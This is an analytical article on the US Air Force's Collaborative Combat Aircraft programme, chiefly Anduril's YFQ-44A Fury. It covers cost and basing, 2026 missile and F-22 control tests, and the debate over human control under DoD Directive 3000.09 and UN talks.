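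The same Congressional Research Service paper cites a 2025 Air Force report to Congress that presents CCAs as an addition to crewed fighters, not a replacement. The Air Force plans for the pilots of crewed aircraft to direct the CCAs, so it cannot simply buy three of them in place of one F-35. Their value depends on how much they add to a formation that already includes expensive fighters.

Pacific wargames favoured larger numbers of simpler CCAs, which is some evidence that numbers matter. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward ‘Scale’* reported that the games led the Air Force to reconsider its plan for a sophisticated, stealthy Increment 2 aircraft. The article does not give the loss rates or prices that the games assumed, and the result would depend heavily on both.

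The wargames also raise the question of whether Fury is cheap enough. *MQ-58 Valkyrie Drones Now Cost $6M-$8M Each* (Trevithick, 2026) gives the November 2026 price of a rival uncrewed jet that the Marine Corps is buying from Kratos. The Air Force's 2027 request would pay for about 140 Valkyries at $7 million each, instead of roughly 30 Increment 1 aircraft. The Valkyrie is not necessarily the better purchase, since price alone does not show whether it could do Fury's job. But Fury looks cheaper when compared only with an F-35 than when compared with other uncrewed aircraft.

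### Range, bases and survival

Distance is a serious problem for any fighter in the Pacific. The Air Force gives a combat radius of 700 nautical miles for the Increment 1 aircraft. Taiwan is about 350 nautical miles from the American air base on Okinawa, but about 1,500 from Guam. Fury could fly from Okinawa, fight near Taiwan and return, but the base is well within reach of Chinese missiles. From Guam, it would need refuelling or an airfield closer to the fighting.

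Anduril replied in its June statement that Fury can take off and land on a short field and has enough ferry range to deploy anywhere in the world. Ferry range is how far an aircraft can fly when it is only moving between bases. A long ferry range would help Fury reach the Pacific but would not extend its combat radius there. The Air Force's answer is to disperse CCAs among many small airfields, as it rehearsed at Edwards in April.

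The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress examine the difficulty of storing and transporting hundreds of large uncrewed aircraft. Military Times reported in April that the Air Force had still not decided where to base CCAs, who would maintain them or how to train the people involved. Helfrich said the Air Force was considering whether Increment 2 aircraft should operate without runways or fly 2,000 miles, which suggests that it does not expect Increment 1 to suit every Pacific mission.

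Critics can also question how long Fury would survive near Chinese air defences. It has no internal weapons bay, as The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A Fury CCA is Now in Production* (2026) points out, so it is easier to detect when armed. Anduril says "thousands of simulations" have shown that Fury will "excel" in a high-end fight, but it has not published them and has an obvious interest in the result.

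The Air Force can instead argue that a CCA does not need to survive as reliably as a crewed fighter. This argument is better, but it holds only if the aircraft stays cheap and factories can replace losses quickly. At close to $30 million per aircraft, the Air Force could not sustain heavy losses from a force of 150 for long.

### Cost growth and unfinished software

New weapons often cost more and arrive later than their buyers expect. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found in 2026 that the Pentagon still had trouble meeting its schedule and capability goals. Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) quoted the GAO's warning about "overly optimistic time frames" across 104 expensive programs. The 12 years in the headline is roughly the average time the programs need to deliver a capability,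 not the length of their delays.

The CCA program has moved much faster so far. It began formal development in 2023 and aims to have aircraft in operational service by the end of the decade. Gen. Dale White, who oversees it, said in March that its leaders had set a cost limit early and stayed "well within that". Competition between two makers and the use of commercial parts should also help control the price. But Sharp pointed out that early aircraft normally cost more than later ones, and outsiders cannot check the Air Force's claims while the price is classified.

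A small error in the unit price would also add more to the total cost as the fleet grew. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement* calculated that 2,000 CCAs, the largest number the Air Force has discussed, could cost as much as $60 billion. A 20% rise in the unit price would add $12 billion.

The Air Force has also accepted the risk of ordering aircraft before it chooses their software. Engineers call this overlap between development and production "concurrency". If later tests show that the software needs a faster computer or another sensor, the Air Force may have to modify aircraft it has already bought. The House Armed Services Committee asked about related risks when it requested a briefing on CCA missions, the controls pilots will use, and whether the makers can move from prototypes to full-scale production.

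The U.S. Air Force's slide deck *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* defends the overlap between development and production, stating "Schedule is sacred – Concurrency is expected". The Air Force reasons that waiting for finished software would delay the aircraft, while a shared interface lets it install a better program later. Fury's flight software already works, and all three competing mission programs have flown on a CCA, so the Air Force is unlikely to be left with aircraft it cannot fly. The greater risk is that it will own dozens of them before it knows how well they perform in combat.

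## Weapons tests, cockpit control and the decision to fire, 2026

The Air Force began testing Fury with weapons in February 2026, four months before it ordered the aircraft into production. Fury fired its first missile in July, and an F-22 pilot directed a Fury in flight in October. The Air Force has promised that a person will always decide when a CCA fires. The tests were consistent with that promise, but public accounts of them do not describe jamming, a choice between several targets or an opponent shooting back.

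### The missile tests

The February flights were captive-carry tests, in which the missile stays attached to the aircraft. Fury carried an inert AIM-120 so engineers could check how the aircraft handled with the missile under its wing. The Air Force described this phase as "focused on safe systems integration — not operational employment" (Trevithick, 2026, *Anduril’s Fury Collaborative Combat Aircraft Is Now Flying With AIM-120 AMRAAM*). Engineers then used simulation to test the data link between aircraft and missile, and to check that Fury carried out an operator's commands precisely.

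On 15 July the Air Force announced that a YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120 missile over the Mojave Desert. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes the target as "digital", so there was no physical object for the missile to hit.

Mark Shushnar, an Anduril vice president, described the sequence in a statement that appears in Trevithick (2026), *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*. Fury took off from Edwards, and Anduril's Lattice software received a target track, a running estimate of a target's position and heading. An operator ordered the aircraft to engage that target, and Fury fired "as instructed". A person therefore authorised the shot, and the software carried out the steps needed to launch. Nothing in the statement suggests that Fury found or chose the target.

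Reports differ on whether the missile was live. *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (Breaking Defense, 2026) called it a live munition, but *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) reported that an Air Force spokesperson said it was inert. Both descriptions could be right if the missile had a working motor and guidance system but no explosive warhead.

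Gen. Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, told Breaking Defense that the missile "was tracking the target". An AIM-120 normally flies the first part of its route using position updates from the launching aircraft, then switches on its own radar to find the target. The target was digital, so the missile could have followed the updates, but there was no aircraft for its radar to detect. Wilsbach may have meant only that it was following the updates. He declined to give more details, citing operational security.

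The public accounts also leave out where the operator was, which sensor supplied the track, how far away the simulated target was and how long Fury took to fire after the order. Anduril called the test a "beyond-line-of-sight strike" without explaining the phrase, which usually means that the operator's link runs through a satellite or another relay.

The test showed that Fury can launch a missile safely on command, but not that it can shoot down an aircraft. Two similar foreign drones, Turkey's Kizilelma and Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, had gone further in late 2025 by each firing a missile at a real target drone.

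### The YFQ-42A fires from an internal bay

General Atomics' YFQ-42A fired its first missile in November 2026. D'Urso (2026) reports in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* that the test took place over the Navy's China Lake range in California. This target was also digital, according to Stassis (2026) in Defense News.

The main difference was that the YFQ-42A fired its missile from an internal bay. Unlike the missiles under Fury's wings, it did not add to the aircraft's radar signature until the bay doors opened. Rogoway (2026) argued in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* that this could mean "the difference between life and death" close to enemy defences. The YFQ-42A can also carry weapons externally, so operators can choose between staying hard to detect and carrying more.

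Fury fired more than four months earlier, but its rival fired from a weapons bay, which Fury cannot do without a redesign. The bay's value in combat depends on the two aircraft's radar signatures, which are secret. Neither firing tested whether enemy radar could detect the aircraft.

### Flights with F-35s and weapons for ground attack

Fury flew in formation with Air Force F-35s in July, during an exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. D'Urso (2026) reported in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury Expands Its Weapons Options With Air-to-Ground Munitions* that the F-35 pilots did not control it. The flight showed that the two types could fly close to each other, but it did not test crewed-uncrewed teaming, in which a pilot in one aircraft directs an uncrewed one.

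In September Anduril released pictures of Fury carrying weapons for attacking ground targets, including 500-pound guided bombs, smaller guided bombs and rocket pods, mounted in pairs under the wings. The pictures showed fit checks, which establish that a weapon fits on an aircraft. Anduril called the configurations "notional". Fury would still need captive-carry flights and test releases before it could use the weapons.

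A move to ground attack would also make it harder to decide whether to fire. Air combat beyond visual range mostly involves telling enemy aircraft from friendly and civilian ones. A ground target may be next to a house, or be a vehicle that both soldiers and civilians use.

### Orders from an F-22

In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot gave "high-level tactical directives" to a single YFQ-44A, according to *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026). Fury's autonomy software turned the orders into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks; the pilot did not steer the aircraft.

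An F-22 pilot had already used a tablet to command a drone, General Atomics' MQ-20 Avenger, on 21 October 2025, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). The 2026 flight was the first in which an F-22 pilot directed one of the aircraft that the Air Force is buying for the CCA program.

The Air Force chose the F-22 as the first fighter to work with CCAs partly because it was available, an official told Breaking Defense (2025). The official also cited the F-22's role in the "pacing environment", a Pentagon term for a possible war with China. The Air Force expects to add other fighters later, including the F-35. The Senate Armed Services Committee has asked for a briefing on the Air Force's plans for the F-35, according to the Congressional Research Service.

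The October flight used one pilot and one drone, and no real weapon was released. The Air Force assumed two CCAs for each fighter, and directing both against several opponents would be a much harder test.

### Can one pilot manage the extra aircraft?

The F-22 has a single seat, so the pilot alone has to fly, watch the sensors, talk to other aircraft and avoid missiles. Directing a CCA adds another job, and a tablet requires the pilot to look down and find the right place to press. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* reported that people had questioned the use of tablets in combat for this reason.

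A fighter flying at Mach 0.9 covers more than two and a half kilometres in ten seconds. If each order took ten seconds, sending three orders to each of two CCAs would take a minute of the pilot's attention. These timings are illustrative, but they show why the design of the controls matters as much as the drone's intelligence.

One way engineers can reduce the load is to build the controls into the fighter. In the 2025 test, the tablet worked through a computer added to the F-22 to make installing new software easier, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. A later test in February replaced the tablet setup with software running directly on the F-22 and a new pilot interface, SlashGear reported.

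The other is to let the drones do more on their own. In November 2026, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew CCAs in formation and carried out tactics for fighting beyond visual range, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026). If the aircraft can coordinate, the pilot can give one order to the group instead of separate orders to each.

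Giving one broad order to several aircraft reduces the pilot's workload but can make it harder to supervise an attack. The pilot knows less about what each aircraft is doing and may have less information when one is ready to fire.

### What US policy requires

Defense Department Directive 3000.09 is the main US policy on autonomy in weapons. The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It is an internal policy, not a law, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

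The 2023 directive requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not set one level for every weapon, and American officials have argued that the right level depends on the weapon, the target and the setting. They have also argued that judgment does not always mean a person controlling each shot by hand. The directive therefore does not ban weapons that choose their own targets.

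It separates weapons by who selects the target:

- **A semi-autonomous weapon** is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It can still find and track possible targets, decide exactly when to fire and guide itself to the target.
- **An autonomous weapon** can select and engage targets after activation without further action by an operator. It remains autonomous even if a person is watching and can stop it.

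The Pentagon's heads of policy and research and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before its formal development begins. A second review, in which the head of acquisition replaces the head of research, must take place before the military fields the weapon. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews for an urgent military need.

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this senior approval. The 2023 version of the directive also exempts some supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against attack. All weapons still need a legal review, and those it covers need realistic testing.

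The Air Force also uses "semi-autonomous" to describe how Fury flies, which is confusing because the way an aircraft flies does not determine what kind of weapon it is. A pilot could fly an aircraft remotely while its weapons picked their own targets.

In the July test, an operator ordered Fury to engage a particular target, so it acted as a semi-autonomous weapon. With different software or different orders, the same aircraft could act as an autonomous weapon. For example, if a pilot ordered Fury to attack any hostile aircraft in an area, the software would have to identify the hostile aircraft and select which to shoot.

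Gen. Dale White, who oversees the program, said the July test showed that a CCA could carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". In the same release, the U.S. Air Force said that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons". It did not define "parameters". The two statements are compatible if the pilot chooses the target and the software handles only the steps that follow, but they would conflict if the parameters could describe a whole class of targets.

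### If an enemy jams the link after the order

Suppose an F-22 pilot selects one enemy aircraft and orders Fury to attack it, and an enemy then jams the radio link between the F-22 and Fury. The stage of the attack determines what Fury is allowed to do as a semi-autonomous weapon.

| Situation when the link fails | What Fury may do | What the pilot loses |
|---|---|---|
| Fury has already fired | Keep sending the missile updates on the chosen target | Knowledge of how the attack is going |
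| Fury has not fired but is still tracking the chosen aircraft | Fire, if the order still applies | The chance to cancel |
| Fury has lost the chosen aircraft and found another | Hold fire | The chance to select the new target |

In the second situation, Fury could fire and still meet the directive's definition, because the pilot has selected the target. But the pilot might have since learned that the target was a friendly aircraft. The directive partly addresses this by requiring weapons to complete attacks within limits of time and place that match the commander's intentions. If Fury could not do so, it would have to end the attack or get further input, and jamming would block that input.

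In the third situation, attacking the new aircraft would make Fury an autonomous weapon. The 2012 version of the directive barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft from choosing new targets when it lost communications.

The Air Force could set a stricter rule requiring Fury to hold fire whenever it loses the link. That would preserve the pilot's ability to cancel, but would also let the enemy disarm the aircraft by jamming the link. The July release says that a human operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times", but doesn't explain how that would work during jamming.

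### The dispute over human control

The Air Force's public promise of human control over weapons has become firmer. In February it said that a human retained authority over weapons release "throughout development and testing", which left open whether this would continue in service. In July it called human oversight a "foundational principle" and said the decision to fire remained "exclusively with a human operator".

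Anduril says the July firing followed the same rule, with an operator ordering the engagement. Palmer Luckey, the company's co-founder, made a broader case for autonomous weapons in a 2025 interview with the CBS program *60 Minutes*. He argued that the real choice was between smart weapons and dumb ones, and that a landmine that could not tell a school bus from a military vehicle was not morally superior. His point about landmines is fair, but it does not show that software can make every targeting decision well, or that Fury should fire without a person's approval.

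Human Rights Watch has campaigned for a treaty to ban weapons that operate without meaningful human control. Its report *Mind the Gap* (2015) argued that such weapons could leave nobody accountable for an unlawful killing. It said that prosecutors would struggle to show that a commander intended or could have foreseen what the machine did, and that legal immunities would protect the military and its contractors from many civil claims.

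Supporters reply that the law places duties on people, and that the person who orders an attack remains responsible for it. This argument is convincing when an operator picks a specific target, as in July, but weaker when the operator relies on a track from another company's sensor that a third company's software has labelled as hostile, because each party can blame another if the label is wrong.

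In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped draft the 2012 directive, warned that autonomous weapons on opposing sides could react to each other faster than people could stop them. Supporters of autonomy see this speed as a reason to use such weapons, since a side that waits for human approval may fire second. The Congressional Research Service notes that future CCAs may respond faster and more effectively than human operators, and suggests that Congress weigh the risks and benefits of relying more on autonomy. Pressure to loosen the Air Force's rule is therefore likely to grow as the software improves.

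In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed banning some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest. The ban would cover weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand or predict, and those that target people. Other autonomous weapons would be restricted by type of target, area, duration and scale, so that a person could supervise them and intervene in time. An autonomous Fury that attacked only military aircraft over open sea would fit those limits more easily than one that attacked vehicles in a town.

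Critics also warn that human approval can become nominal when the person pressing the button lacks the time or information to question the machine's output. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the system worked largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust it.

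This objection applies most directly to Fury as the Air Force describes it, with a person approving each attack, because it concerns how much that approval is worth. Defenders can answer that an F-22 pilot has their own sensors and may have more time to check a distant target than a Patriot crew facing an apparent missile attack. But this answer holds only if the pilot is not overloaded. Testers could check by giving pilots some false targets while they direct several CCAs and counting how many they reject.

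### The UN decision to draft rules

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

The governments did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

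The experts must also decide which weapons the rules should cover. If they adopt a definition like the Pentagon's, the rules would not cover Fury as long as an operator selects every target. A rule that also required the operator to have enough time and information to refuse could affect how the Air Force designs the F-22's controls and how many CCAs it assigns to one pilot.
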